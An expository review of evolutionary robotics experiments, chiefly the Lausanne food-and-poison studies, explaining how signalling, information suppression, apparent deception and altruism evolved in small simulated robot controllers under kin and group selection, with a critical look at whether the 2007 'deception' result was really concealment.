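# Deception and Altruism in Evolved Robots, and What They Suggest About Cooperation Among Artificial Agents

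## How robots are evolved, and what counts as signalling, deception and altruism

Evolutionary robotics produces control programs for robots by breeding them instead of writing them. The experimenter starts with random programs, tests them in robots, keeps those that score best, recombines and mutates them, and repeats the process for hundreds of generations. Engineers use the method to find controllers that are hard to design by hand. It appeals to biologists because it lets them study how behaviour evolves. Animal signals leave no fossils, and most highly social species breed too slowly for anyone to watch their behaviour evolve in a laboratory, but a population of simulated robots can pass through 500 generations in less than a week.

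From the mid-2000s, a group in Lausanne around the roboticist Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller used artificial evolution to study how social behaviour arises. In some populations, the robots evolved to light a lamp where they had found food, and other robots drove towards it. In other populations, they evolved to keep the lamp dark at the food. In a later experiment, some robots gave up food to others. The experimenters fixed the robots' bodies, the arena, the scoring and the rules of breeding, but these behaviours arose through selection rather than programming. The results bear on old questions about animal signals and altruism. They are also small cases of concealment and cooperation arising in artificial agents, in which every number can be inspected.

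### One generation, step by step

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis from the Lausanne group, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a full generation. The robots are small tracked machines, 12 cm across, with a 360-degree camera, sensors that detect the colour of the floor, and a ring of blue lights. Each population has 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten.

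Each robot's behaviour comes from a neural network, and a very small one. Eleven inputs connect directly to three outputs, which set the speed of the left track, the speed of the right track, and whether the lamp is on. Two inputs register food and poison under the robot. Eight give the amount of red and of blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. The last has a constant value of −1, so that the robot does something even when it sees nothing. Every connection has a weight, a number between −1 and 1, and twenty times a second the network computes each output as

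output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights leading to that output, and tanh is a function that squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1. If the result for the lamp is above zero, the lamp is on.

Connecting eleven inputs to three outputs takes 33 weights. The software stores each weight in 8 bits, which allows 256 values, so the robot's genome is a string of 264 bits that specifies the whole controller. In the first generation the bits are random, and the robots have no information about how to move or what to look for. Much of what the experimenters later described as honesty or concealment depends on a few of these weights. For example, a positive weight between the food input and the lamp output pushes the lamp towards "on" when the robot is at food, and a negative one pushes it towards "off".

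In each trial, the software puts a group of ten robots into the arena at random positions and lets them forage for one minute, or 1,200 cycles of the network. A robot gains a point for every cycle it spends on the food and loses a point for every cycle it spends on the poison. Its fitness is its total score over ten trials. A robot's weights stay the same throughout its trials, so adaptation happens only between generations.

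In the simplest version of selection, the software ranks all 1,000 robots and keeps the genomes of the best 200. It then draws random pairs from this pool. With a probability of 0.2, it recombines a pair by cutting both genomes at the same random point and exchanging the pieces, and it keeps one of the two results. Each of the 264 bits then has a one per cent chance of mutating, so a new genome has about 2.6 altered bits on average. The software divides the new genomes into 100 groups of ten, discards the old generation, and starts the next round of trials.

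Mitri ran this cycle for 500 generations, and ran every version of the experiment 20 times, each time from new random genomes. These independent runs, called replicates, matter because mutation and recombination are random, so a behaviour that appeared in a single run might be an accident.

The robots are evolved in simulation because evolving physical robots would take too long. In *Using Robots to Understand Social Behavior*, Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues (2012) calculated how long one of the Lausanne experiments would have taken with physical robots. In each of 500 generations, 100 groups foraged for 20 minutes each. Run one after another, these trials would take a million minutes, or almost two years, for each experimental condition. The simulation took less than a week on 40 computers. The simulators model friction, mass and collisions, and the simulated robots take up space, block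 one another's view and have sensors of limited range. Several of the findings depend on these properties.

The usual worry about simulation is the "reality gap", the mismatch between a simulated robot or environment and the real one. A controller can evolve to rely on a feature of the simulator that no real arena has. The Lausanne group loaded evolved genomes into physical robots at the end of the 2007 experiment, and Mitri reports that these robots behaved as the simulated ones had.

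Another way around the gap is to run evolution on the robots themselves. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) calls this embodied evolution. Robots that meet pass each other their genomes, and each robot occasionally replaces its own controller with a variant of one it has received, with no central program ranking the robots. The experimenter may set a task and a score, but need not. Without a score, a genome's fitness is its success in getting copied, which depends on whether the robot carrying it survives and meets others.

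### Signals, deception and altruism without intentions

A robot stands at food with its lamp on, and a second robot sees the light from across the arena and drives towards it. Evolutionary biologists would classify the first robot's behaviour by how it came about and who gains from it.

Suppose all the robots' lamps flicker at random. Robots that are good at finding food stay near it, so the area around the food has the most robots and emits the most blue light. A robot that drives towards blue light will therefore tend to find food. The light is then a *cue*, which is information that a robot gives away as a by-product of its behaviour. Other robots benefit from the cue, but the flicker did not evolve because of that benefit.

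A *signal* is a behaviour that evolved because of its effect on receivers, and that works because their response evolved too. A blue lamp that lights up at food would be a signal if robots with it left more descendants because the light drew others in, and if driving towards blue light had spread because it had advantages of its own. How signalling starts is an old puzzle, because a signal is useless until others respond to it, and that response can't evolve without something to respond to. The usual solution is that cues come first. Mitri gives the example of an injured bird: a predator can tell from its awkward movements that it is easy prey. Once predators reliably go after birds that move this way, a healthy bird can gain by faking an injury and leading the predator away from its young.

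The bird is also an example of *functional deception*, which is signalling that benefits the sender by leading receivers to act against their own interest. A robot would deceive in this way by lighting its lamp far from the food and drawing rivals away from it. Harm is measured against a receiver that never saw the signal. If a robot that followed the blue light ate less than one blind to it would have, the light harmed the follower, and the lighting was deceptive if it evolved because of that harm.

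A robot can also keep its place at the food by turning off its light. This is *information suppression*, evolved behaviour that reduces what others can learn from a robot without necessarily misleading them. A robot that looks for a blue light and finds none has lost a hint, but it is no worse off than a blind robot. Suppression is easy to confuse with deception, because a population whose lamps are dark at the food and lit elsewhere could be doing either. The only way to tell them apart is to measure how the light affects the robots that see it.

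*Altruism* is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises that of others. The lamp in these experiments uses no energy, but lighting it can still lower a robot's score. If the food has room for only some of the group, the robots it attracts may push it off and gain points while it loses them. Mitri follows the biological convention of counting losses and gains in fitness over the whole lifetime, so a robot that gives way once and later profits from having done so is not an altruist. If the food lay under a lid that only two robots together could lift, calling a partner would be *mutualism*, cooperation from which every participant gains directly, even if the robot lit the same lamp at the same moment.

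None of these definitions requires intention or understanding. They refer to effects on fitness and to the history of selection, so biologists can call it deception when great tits give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from crowded feeding spots, without settling what the tits have in mind. The question is easier to settle for the robots, because 33 weights are too few to represent a belief about what another robot believes.

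But the same feature of the definitions means that nobody can recognise a signal or a deception just by watching. The experimenter has to disable the lamps and evolve the population again, make the robots blind to blue light, or force the lamps to flicker at random, and then see how the scores change.

### Relatedness and the level of selection

Two settings in the breeding program determine whether helping is advantageous. One is relatedness (r), which is how much more genetically alike the members of a group are than random members of the population. The experimenter sets it when sorting the new genomes into groups. To get r = 1, the software makes 100 new genomes and copies each ten times, so every group consists of clones. To get r = 0, it makes 1,000 new genomes and assigns them to groups at random.

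In Mitri's experiments, r is the average chance that another member of a robot's group is its clone. Intermediate values of r require groups in which some robots are clones of each other and others are not. For example, a group of eight might contain three copies of one genome, three of a second and two of a third. Six of the robots then have two clones among their seven companions and the other two have one, so r = (6 × 2/7 + 2 × 1/7) / 8 = 0.25. All the genomes in an evolved population are somewhat similar because they descend from a few successful ancestors, but this similarity does not count towards r.

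A mutation might make a robot light its lamp at food, where space is short. In a group of strangers, the robot loses points to competitors that are no more likely than the rest of the population to carry the mutation, so the mutation becomes rarer. In a group of clones, every robot that the light attracts carries the same mutation. The signalling robot eats less, but if the group as a whole gets more food, more copies of the mutation reach the next generation.

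The other setting is the level of selection, which determines whether genomes are chosen by the score of the individual robot or of its whole group. Under individual selection, the software takes the best 200 robots regardless of group. Under group selection, it ranks the 100 groups by average score and takes every robot from the best 20, including those with low scores. A robot that lost its place at the food to a companion is then at no disadvantage against that companion. Its own score matters only through the average, so selection favours lighting the lamp whenever the group gains more than the robot loses, even if the robots are unrelated. By this reasoning, signalling food should be a losing strategy only among unrelated robots under individual selection.

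The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the effect of relatedness into a formula in 1964. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours altruism when

rb − c > 0,

where c is the cost to the actor and b the benefit to the recipient, both in units of fitness. Say that helping costs the helper 1 unit and brings the recipient 3. The threshold is r = c/b = 1/3. Among clones the sum is 1 × 3 − 1 = 2, and helping spreads. At r = 0.25 it is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and helping dies out, although the recipient still gains three times what the helper loses. Between strangers only the cost remains. The reason for measuring r against the population average is visible here too: help that goes to an average member of the population benefits carriers and non-carriers of the helping gene in proportion to their numbers, and leaves the gene as common as it was, minus the helper's loss.

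The rule is hard to test in animals because researchers can rarely measure b and c in the wild. In robot experiments, they can set both values, as the Lausanne group later did.

### Evolved communication before the Lausanne experiments

Researchers had been evolving communication in simulated agents since the early 1990s, mostly in agents that needed only to coordinate. In one of the first studies, by Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer, immobile females evolved signals that guided blind males to them, and both sexes benefited from every meeting.

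Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, objected that such models gave agents a channel used only for signalling, and so could not explain where signals come from. Quinn's simulated robots had only wheels and short-range proximity sensors. Each pair had ten seconds to travel 25 cm together without colliding or moving out of sensor range, and a solution evolved in 27 of 30 runs. In the run that Quinn analysed, the first robot to face its partner moved close and rocked back and forth. Once the partner had also turned, it reversed away and the first robot followed. Both the rocking and the reversing had evolved from manoeuvres for avoiding collisions.

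Arranz, Noble and Silverman (2011), in *The origins of communication revisited*, got much the same dance from robots with different sensors and a different kind of controller, so the result is probably not a quirk of one design. The researchers were less sure that the dance was communication. Each robot might just be adapted to its partner's regular movements, without either having evolved a distinct behaviour *because* it informs the other. This doubt is fair, and the definition of a signal given above makes it hard to resolve.

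In *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents* (2007), Marocco and Nolfi gave their robots a way to signal but no reward for using it. Teams of four had to spread themselves evenly over two target areas. After 100 generations, the best teams used four or five different signals. Robots made one signal when alone in a target area, which attracted others, and another when the area already held two robots. Teams whose robots could not hear one another's signals did significantly worse.

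Quinn's partners always received the same score, and each of Marocco and Nolfi's teams consisted of four copies of one genome, scored as a team, so no robot in either experiment could gain at a partner's expense. A signal that helps only the receiver is harder to explain. Ackley and Littman (1994), in *Altruism in the evolution of communication*, found that truthful signalling could evolve without any benefit to the speaker if agents lived, bred and talked locally, so that they talked mostly to relatives. Truthful signalling also opened a niche for what they called information parasites. *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (Wagner, Reggia and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar result from a 1996 simulation by Michael Oliphant. When only hearers gained, a shared code appeared only if agents both signalled to and mated with their neighbours.

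Ezequiel Di Paolo analysed a similar model in 1999 and concluded that kin selection could not fully account for the effect, and that spatial arrangement could itself play a major part. Mitri also points out that relatives who live close together compete with each other, which can cancel the advantage of helping them.

Mirolli and Parisi (2005), in *How can we explain the emergence of a language…*, excluded spatial position as a factor and varied kinship directly. Their agents walked down a corridor towards a mushroom that was either edible or poisonous, while another agent next to the mushroom sent a signal. When speakers were chosen at random, the signals went through a cycle. They first became informative by accident, because agents that had evolved to tell the mushrooms apart tended to emit different signals for the two kinds. Hearers came to rely on these signals, which gave speakers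 who sent misleading ones an advantage over those they misled, and the code collapsed. The code improved when the speaker was more often the hearer's sibling, and a one-in-ten chance of being a sibling worked almost as well as certainty.

Mitri treats these results only as indicative, because Mirolli and Parisi gave no statistical analysis and their agents lost nothing by speaking. Mitri says this left the effects of relatedness and the level of selection largely unexplored in the case that matters most for foraging animals, where an individual that shares information about food ends up with less food.

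## The food and poison experiment of 2007: honest and deceptive signals from the same robots

Earlier simulations had left open what evolves when a robot gets less food by sharing information about it. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested this case in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They bred the Lausanne robots in groups of clones and in groups of strangers, and selected them either individually or as whole groups. The theory of kin and group selection predicted that lighting a lamp at the food would fail to spread only among strangers selected individually. It did fail to spread there, and these robots instead lit their lamps mostly away from the food. Other robots still tended to drive towards the light, and the populations scored lower than populations without lamps. The researchers called this deceptive signalling.

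### An arena where company costs food

The arena measured 3 m by 3 m. The food stood 1 m from one corner and the poison 1 m from the opposite corner. Both glowed red all the time, and a robot could see both from anywhere in the arena, but they looked the same through its camera. A circle of grey paper, 25 cm in radius, lay under the food and a similar black one under the poison. A robot's floor sensors could detect the colour only once it had driven onto the paper, so a robot on its own had to drive to one of the red lights to learn whether it was food or poison.

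A robot already standing on one of the papers has information that the others lack, and it can pass this on with its blue lamp. Producing light carries no direct penalty, but it can attract competitors. At most eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other away from the food. The authors wanted signaling to have this kind of disadvantage because communication in nature nearly always does, either by using energy or by increasing competition for whatever the signal reveals. They did not measure how many points a robot lost by attracting others, but with room for eight of the ten, the loss was probably modest.

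The controller in the 2007 experiment is slightly smaller than the one in Mitri's thesis. It has ten inputs, three outputs and 30 weights, stored in 240 bits, and lacks the constant input. Ten of the weights control the lamp and the other 20 control the tracks, so signalling and the response to signals can evolve separately. The inputs for food and poison also give the robot a slight memory. Each jumps to 1 when the robot detects the paper and shrinks by 5 per cent per cycle after the robot leaves, so about a third of the value remains after a second. Otherwise, the robot reacts only to what it sees at that moment.

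Even a network this small can produce fairly specific signalling. Red light is visible almost everywhere in the arena, so positive weights from the red inputs to the lamp would keep the lamp on nearly all the time. A strongly negative weight from the food input would then turn it off at the food and leave it on elsewhere.

### Four breeding schemes and their controls

Relatedness was either 1 or 0, and selection acted on either individuals or groups (which the paper calls colonies), giving four treatments. Floreano and colleagues ran 20 replicates of each treatment for 500 generations, then repeated the runs with the blue lamps disabled, for a total of 160 evolutionary runs.

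The controls were necessary because the breeding schemes differ in how well they improve foraging, even when no robot can signal. Among robots without working lamps, clones under group selection scored highest and unrelated robots under group selection lowest, with the two individually selected treatments in between. The researchers attribute this to differences in the efficiency of selection. Group selection among unrelated robots is plausibly inefficient because it keeps poor foragers that happened to be in good groups. Comparing scores across treatments therefore reveals little about signalling, and the effect of signalling has to be measured by comparing robots with and without working lamps within each treatment.

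The controls also show that the robots could find the food without communicating, so signals could only speed up a search that already worked. In every treatment the robots evolved to find the food quickly and stay there, and more than half reached it in the first 30 seconds of a one-minute trial.

In a supplement to the paper, Floreano and colleagues defined two scores, each running from −1 to 1, to describe what had evolved. The signalling score is the share of its time at the food that a robot has its lamp on, minus the same share for its time at the poison. A robot with its lamp on for 90 per cent of its time at the food and 10 per cent of its time at the poison would score 0.8. For the response score, the experimenters placed a robot 50 cm from a stationary robot with its lamp on and checked, after ten cycles (half a second), whether it had moved closer or further away. They tested every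 robot four times, and the score is

(approaches − retreats) / number of tests.

They averaged both scores over all 100 groups, so each replicate has one value for signalling and one for response.

The signalling score alone is not enough to distinguish a warning from a lure or from simple concealment, because it covers lamp use only at the two paper circles, which make up less than 5 per cent of the arena. A robot that lights its lamp only at the poison scores −1, but so does one that lights it everywhere except at the food.

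### Food signals and poison signals

Clones under group selection evolved two different systems of communication. In 12 of the 20 replicates, the robots lit their lamps mainly near the food, and in all 12 they were attracted to blue light. In the other eight, they lit their lamps mainly near the poison, and in seven of these they were repelled by blue light. Either way, the blue light helped them tell the two red lights apart. Nothing in the design linked blue to food or poison, so the signal's meaning evolved along with the behaviour. Signalling and response were closely correlated across the 20 replicates (rank correlation 0.74).

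This association would be expected if the signal and the response to it each create selection for the other. A robot does better by approaching blue light if others light their lamps at the food, and a group of clones does better by lighting their lamps at the food if its members approach blue light. The same reasoning applies to lighting lamps at the poison and avoiding blue light. Although one system was clearly worse, neither replaced the other in the last 200 generations.

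Populations that signalled food had a mean score of 259.6 (standard deviation 29.5), and those that signalled poison had a mean of 197.0 (standard deviation 16.8). The scale of these figures is puzzling, because the paper defines a robot's performance as its total over ten trials of 1,200 cycles, which could reach 12,000. Mitri gives the same results on a scale that is easier to interpret, the time spent at the food minus the time spent at the poison, divided by the length of the trial. Food signallers scored 0.43 and poison signallers 0.33.

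The authors suggest two reasons why food signals worked better. The first is that a robot at the food gains by staying and can keep its lamp on while it feeds, whereas a robot at the poison loses points until it leaves. A poison signal therefore tends to disappear as robots get better at avoiding poison. The second is that feeding robots surround the food and block its red light, but their blue lamps remain visible, so the signal works even when the food is hard to see.

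Both systems also evolved among clones selected individually and among unrelated robots selected by group, and food signals again led to higher scores. But poison signalling was much weaker in these populations, as the table shows. Robots had their lamps on for only about a fifth of their time at the poison, compared with four fifths among clones selected by group. In four replicates, the population switched from this weak poison signal to signalling food during the last 200 generations.

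| Group members | Selection | What evolved | Share of time at the poison with lamp on, in poison-signalling populations | Average score compared with disabled lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Group | Food signals (12 replicates) or poison signals (8) | 82.3% | Higher |
| Clones | Individual | Food signals or poison signals | 18.3% | Higher |
| Unrelated | Group | Food signals or poison signals | 24.0% | Higher |
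| Unrelated | Individual | Lamps on mostly away from the food | – | Lower |

According to Mitri, working lamps raised the average score by 7.1 to 16.7 per cent in the three treatments where they helped. Clones evolved useful signals even when selection acted on individuals, and unrelated robots evolved them when selection acted on groups, so either relatedness or group selection was enough on its own. The authors see a parallel in nature, where elaborate communication occurs mostly among kin, as in the chemical signals of social insects and clonal bacteria. They consider humans the notable exception and suggest that reciprocity and reputation may explain it.

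Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, later classed the food signal as altruistic because robots that revealed the food's position faced more competition there. They added that such signalling never evolved among unrelated robots under individual selection. This is a fair reading of the results, although the harm to the signaller is inferred from the crowding.

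### Lamps on away from the food

Among unrelated robots under individual selection, the lamps lowered the average score by 4.7 per cent compared with the controls, a small but statistically significant drop. In all 20 replicates, the robots tended to have their lamps on when far from the food.

In 17 of the 20 replicates, the robots were still attracted to blue light, even though robots should evolve to avoid it if it marks places without food, as most of the poison-signalling clones did. If attraction and repulsion had been equally likely, a result this lopsided would have occurred less than three times in a thousand.

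Floreano and colleagues proposed a historical explanation. In the first generations, the lamps go on and off at random. Once the robots have evolved to gather at the food, their light is a cue to where the food is, so genomes that make a robot drive towards blue light become more common.

Once most robots are attracted to blue light, however, a robot that feeds with its lamp on draws competitors to its food. Unrelated robots selected as individuals gain nothing that offsets this loss, so genomes that keep the lamp off near food should do better. According to the authors, the robots then evolved a deceptive strategy of lighting their lamps far from the food, which reduced competition at the food by exploiting an attraction that had evolved when following blue light was still beneficial.

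If this is right, the attraction should fade once it no longer benefits the robots. It did weaken significantly over the last 200 generations, though it had not disappeared by generation 500.

The paper offers this account as a "potential explanation", and the evidence for it is uneven. The paper mentions a separate experiment in which robots forced to emit light at random evolved an attraction to blue. This supports the account of how the attraction began, although the paper doesn't include the data. The later weakening of the attraction fits the rest of the account. But no experiment in the paper tested whether the robots evolved to light their lamps away from the food *because* this lured others there, and the case for deception depends on that causal claim.

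### Whether it was deception

Whether "deceptive" is the right word for the robots' signals depends on what counts as misleading a receiver. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis agree with the philosopher Brian Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they argue that his formal definition counts too many signals as deceptive.

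In one of their examples, whether a signal seems deceptive depends on what the receiver's payoff is compared with. Females of an imaginary species are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with a probability of 1/3, and a male has to choose where to mate. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send another. The shared signal is vague but accurate. Skyrms's formula still counts it as deceptive when an amphibious female sends it, because it raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2 and the male gets a payoff of 8 instead of the 10 he would get if he knew her type. Yet males still benefit from responding to the signals, since they get 8.7 on average and could get at most 6.7 without them.

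The same ambiguity affects the robots. Any robot that searches among dark or badly placed lamps does worse than one that knows where the food is, so by that standard concealment and deception are much the same. Mitri uses a stricter standard, comparing receivers with robots that never see the light. If receivers only do worse than they would with an inadvertent cue, such as randomly flickering lamps, Mitri calls the signal unreliable instead of deceptive.

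The lower score is the paper's best evidence that the light did harm by the stricter standard, since robots in the control populations never saw any blue light. But the controls had evolved separately for 500 generations, and the comparison doesn't show which robots lost points or why. In a later analysis of the same treatment, Mitri attributed the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots with the most extreme reactions to blue light, whether attraction or repulsion. These robots scored 0.01 on average, against 0.29 for those with the best-performing level of attraction. They can hardly account for the whole loss, because raising so few robots from 0.01 to 0.29 would improve the population's average by only about 2 per cent, roughly half of the loss. Mitri's analysis does suggest that most robots did not lose many points by following misplaced lights.

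The pattern of signalling is weaker evidence still, because it can evolve where no robot has anything to gain by deceiving another. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that had to find a patch of food they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could emit a simple signal, and its partner could sense the direction it came from. The partners were clones and shared a single score, so their interests were identical. In one run, the robots signalled 99.8 per cent of the time when away from the food and 82.5 per cent of the time when on it. Each robot used the signal to locate its partner, and the score fell from 0.600 to 0.203 when Montes-Gonzalez randomised the signal's apparent direction.

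A similar beacon evolved in a larger arena, where the pair scored 0.229, while a pair from another run that had evolved no signal scored 0.387. These are single runs, and the robots differ from the Lausanne ones in many ways. Still, a pair with no conflict of interest showed all three observations behind the claim of deception: the robots signalled more away from the food, receivers used the signal, and the pair scored lower than robots without one.

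The robots' continuing attraction to blue light also has more than one possible explanation. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, summarise the standard expectation in biology that, at evolutionary equilibrium, signals should be reliable enough on average that receivers gain more by responding than by ignoring them. If the robots were near equilibrium at generation 500, their attraction would suggest that following blue light still helped the average follower a little, perhaps because enough lamps remained on in the crowd at the food. If they were far from equilibrium, they may have been following a light that no longer helped them, and the attraction would have kept declining. The decline over the last 200 generations supports the second explanation, but it could also have levelled off before the attraction reached zero.

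It is also unclear how the signaller would benefit. A robot that lights its lamp away from the food isn't feeding. If it lures a rival away, the robots already at the food get the extra space, and the signaller benefits only if it arrives later in the same trial and finds more room. The rival's lower score also helps it, but only slightly, because selection ranks all 1,000 robots and only nine others share its arena. Keeping the lamp off at the food protects the robot's own place immediately. Lighting the lamp doesn't itself lower a robot's score, so robots can leave it on elsewhere without penalty. Selection for darkness at the food could therefore produce the whole pattern, with the lit lamps elsewhere left over from the random start.

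Three further tests could have separated these possibilities:

- Make some robots in an evolved population blind to blue light and compare their scores with those of their companions. If the light deceives, the blind ones should do better.
- Switch off some robots' lamps everywhere except at the food, where their behaviour stays as it evolved. If luring pays, these robots should lose points.
- Evolve new populations in which no robot can see blue light. If lamps still come on mostly away from the food, the pattern does not depend on deceiving anyone.

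The authors soon moved away from the word "deception". In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) repeated this treatment, followed the lamps generation by generation, and described the outcome as concealment. Mitri writes in the thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other". But the original description has persisted in other fields. *After 150 years of watching*, a 2022 article on the study of animal behaviour, treats the 2007 result as a sign that functional deception can emerge at low levels of complexity, and proposes that researchers compare species by how complex and flexible their deception is.

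## How competing robots came to hide the food

The 2007 paper offered only a conjecture about why unrelated robots followed blue light while keeping their own lamps off at the food. Two years later, Mitri and colleagues tested it with two versions of the same treatment, in which unrelated robots were selected individually. In one version, the software switched the lamps on and off at random, so the robots could evolve a response to light but could not evolve signals. In the other, the genome controlled the lamps, as in 2007. Each version had 20 replicates of 500 generations.

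### Light as an accidental cue

In the random version, each robot's lamp had a 50 per cent chance of being on at each of the 1,200 time steps in a trial, wherever the robot was. A single lamp was therefore no guide to the food, but the group's light still showed where it was because robots gathered there. If six of the ten robots are feeding, on average three lit lamps surround a paper circle covering 2.4 per cent of the arena, and two more are scattered over the rest. From the third generation onwards, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere.

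Attraction to blue light evolved almost as quickly and was significant after generation 9. From then until the end, the populations' average response score was 0.2, meaning that approaches outnumbered retreats by about 20 in every 100 tests. Robots earned no points for approaching a lamp, but those that did so reached the food sooner.

This version includes the data that the 2007 paper left out and confirms that robots can evolve to follow a light that no robot uses as a signal.

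### Measuring the information in the light

To track how much the robots' light revealed about the food's location, the researchers had to account for where the robots were as well as how often they lit up. They used the receiver's camera, which divides the view into quarters. At every time step until a robot reached the food, the software ranked the quarters from the most blue light to the least and recorded the rank of the one that contained the food. This gave four proportions, from p₁, the share of time steps in which the food lay in the brightest quarter, to p₄, the share in which it lay in the darkest.

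If the light has no connection with the food, each share is 0.25. The more uneven the shares, the more a robot could learn from the light. Mitri and colleagues measured the unevenness with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Four equal shares give the highest possible entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39. If the food always lies in the quarter with the same rank, the entropy is zero. The information index puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

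I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

Suppose the food lies in the brightest quarter 40 per cent of the time, and in the progressively dimmer quarters 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The four terms of the sum are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, so H is 1.280 and I is (1.386 − 1.280) / 1.386, or about 0.08. A robot that always drove towards the brightest quarter would choose correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so the light can be a useful hint even when the index is less than a tenth of its maximum. Even among clones, which gain by showing one another the food, the index averaged only 0.16 in a later experiment that Mitri ran with groups of eight.

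Two properties of the index limit its use as evidence of deception. It includes the time steps in which a robot sees no blue light, so it can fall because lamps go dark, even if the remaining ones are as accurate as before. It also measures only how much a robot could learn from the light, not whether the light leads toward or away from the food, so a consistently misleading light would score as high as a consistently helpful one. If the shares in the example were reversed, with the food in the darkest quarter 40 per cent of the time, the index would still be 0.08, but a robot that followed the light would usually be driving away from the food.

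### From cue to concealment

When the genome controlled the lamps, evolution began in much the same way. The genomes were random, so for the first three generations the lamps were on about half the time everywhere in the arena. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, the information index rose, and it peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The index would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and equally likely to be in any of the other three the rest of the time.

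The index then fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 22, it was always significantly lower than in the populations with random lamps. The robots had begun to light their lamps less often, especially near the food. After generation 52, they were significantly less likely to light up at the food than at the poison in every generation, and less likely than in the rest of the arena in all but one. By the end, their lamps were on for about 12 per cent of the time they spent at the food.

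The robots' attraction to light kept rising until generation 36, 20 generations after the information in the light had peaked, and then declined until about generation 200. From generation 36 onwards it averaged 0.06, less than a third of the level in the populations with random lamps, where it had continued to rise. This comparison is the main advance on the 2007 experiment. The two sets of populations differed only in whether lamp use could evolve, so the weaker attraction must have resulted from how the robots used their lamps.

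A cue of this kind need not lead to concealment. Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, evolved pairs of simulated agents on a circular track with five feeding sites and a nest. Only one agent in each pair could detect food, and the pair's score was the share of time the other spent at the right site. The informed agent's arrival time at the nest came to vary with the position of the food, which created an accidental cue. On average, the pairs were outscoring pairs that could not communicate just one or two generations later. By the end, 38 of the 40 populations relied on the timing. Because the partners shared a score, neither could gain by hiding the cue.

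### Why the lamps never went completely dark

In 500 generations the information index did not fall to zero, and the populations remained attracted to blue light, even though a robot competing with strangers would seem to do best by never lighting its lamp at the food. In *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (2009), a feature on the science news site PhysOrg, Mitri said that evolution need not arrive at the "optimal" solution, which here would be complete suppression.

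Mitri and colleagues attribute the result to feedback between how robots use their lamps and how other robots respond to the light. While the light is informative, it strongly attracts robots, so a robot that feeds with its lamp on soon draws competitors. Genomes that keep the lamp off at the food have a clear advantage, so they spread and the light becomes less informative. Robots then benefit less from following it, and their attraction to it weakens. But because a lit lamp now draws fewer competitors, a mutation that turns the lamp back on does its carrier little harm and can persist. If many such mutations accumulate, the light becomes informative again and selection again favors hiding the food. In these runs, the population took 50 to 100 generations to settle at the point where selection removes lit lamps about as fast as mutation restores them.

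Mutation restores them quickly. About 59 per cent of new genomes have at least one mutation in the eleven weights that control the lamp. Many of these changes are too small to matter, but selection acts on the others in every generation.

Even if each robot rarely lights its lamp, a group of feeding robots will often reveal the food. If six robots are feeding and each has its lamp on 12 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one lamp is on 54 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88⁶).

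The direct evidence for the feedback is fairly weak. The researchers estimated the selection pressure in each generation from the rank correlation, across all 1,000 robots, between how often a robot lit up at the food and its score. If the explanation is right, selection against lighting up should be stronger in generations when the robots are more attracted to light. The strength of this selection did correlate positively with attraction to light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 replicates. Most of the variation in selection pressure must have had other causes.

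The researchers also tested the role of mutation by cutting the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their usual values at generation 250. They did not do this from the start because the populations needed diversity to evolve good foraging. At the lower rate, only about one new genome in 40 has any mutation. The robots' use of their lights at the food fell from 12 to 8 per cent of the time, as expected if mutation was helping to maintain this behaviour.

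But neither the information index nor the attraction to light changed significantly. Mitri and colleagues point out that the robots also foraged better with fewer mutations, so they were more concentrated at the food. A denser crowd with fewer lit lamps could reveal as much about the food's location as before. This is plausible, although a non-significant difference doesn't show that the levels were equal. The mean of 0.08 may also be a poor guide to the typical population, since the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.24. If that is the spread across the 20 replicates, as the methods section implies, the lamps must have been almost always off at the food in most populations and on much of the time in one or two.

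### Variation among the evolved robots

The robots evolved different ways of signalling and responding to signals. Over the last ten generations of the main experiment, 61.5 per cent of them never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Blue light repelled 32.6 per cent of the robots, and another 36.1 per cent were more than twice as attracted to it as the average. The average was only about 0.05, so even twice that is a fairly weak attraction.

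The researchers attribute this variety to relaxed selection. When the light contains little information, a robot loses little by responding to it in an unusual way, so unusual genomes survive. As evidence, they report that attraction varied more in these populations than in those with random lamps, where the light was more informative. The difference was statistically significant but small, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.13. Most of the variation was therefore present even under stronger selection on the response, and the high mutation rate may account for much of it.

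Mitri and colleagues suggest that a similar balance may help explain why animals with conflicting interests vary so much in their signals and camouflage. The colouring of some moths, for example, varies more within a species than biologists can easily explain. Mitri extends the idea to animal societies that punish cheats. Policing brings less benefit once it has made cheating rare, so some cheating and some policing may persist.

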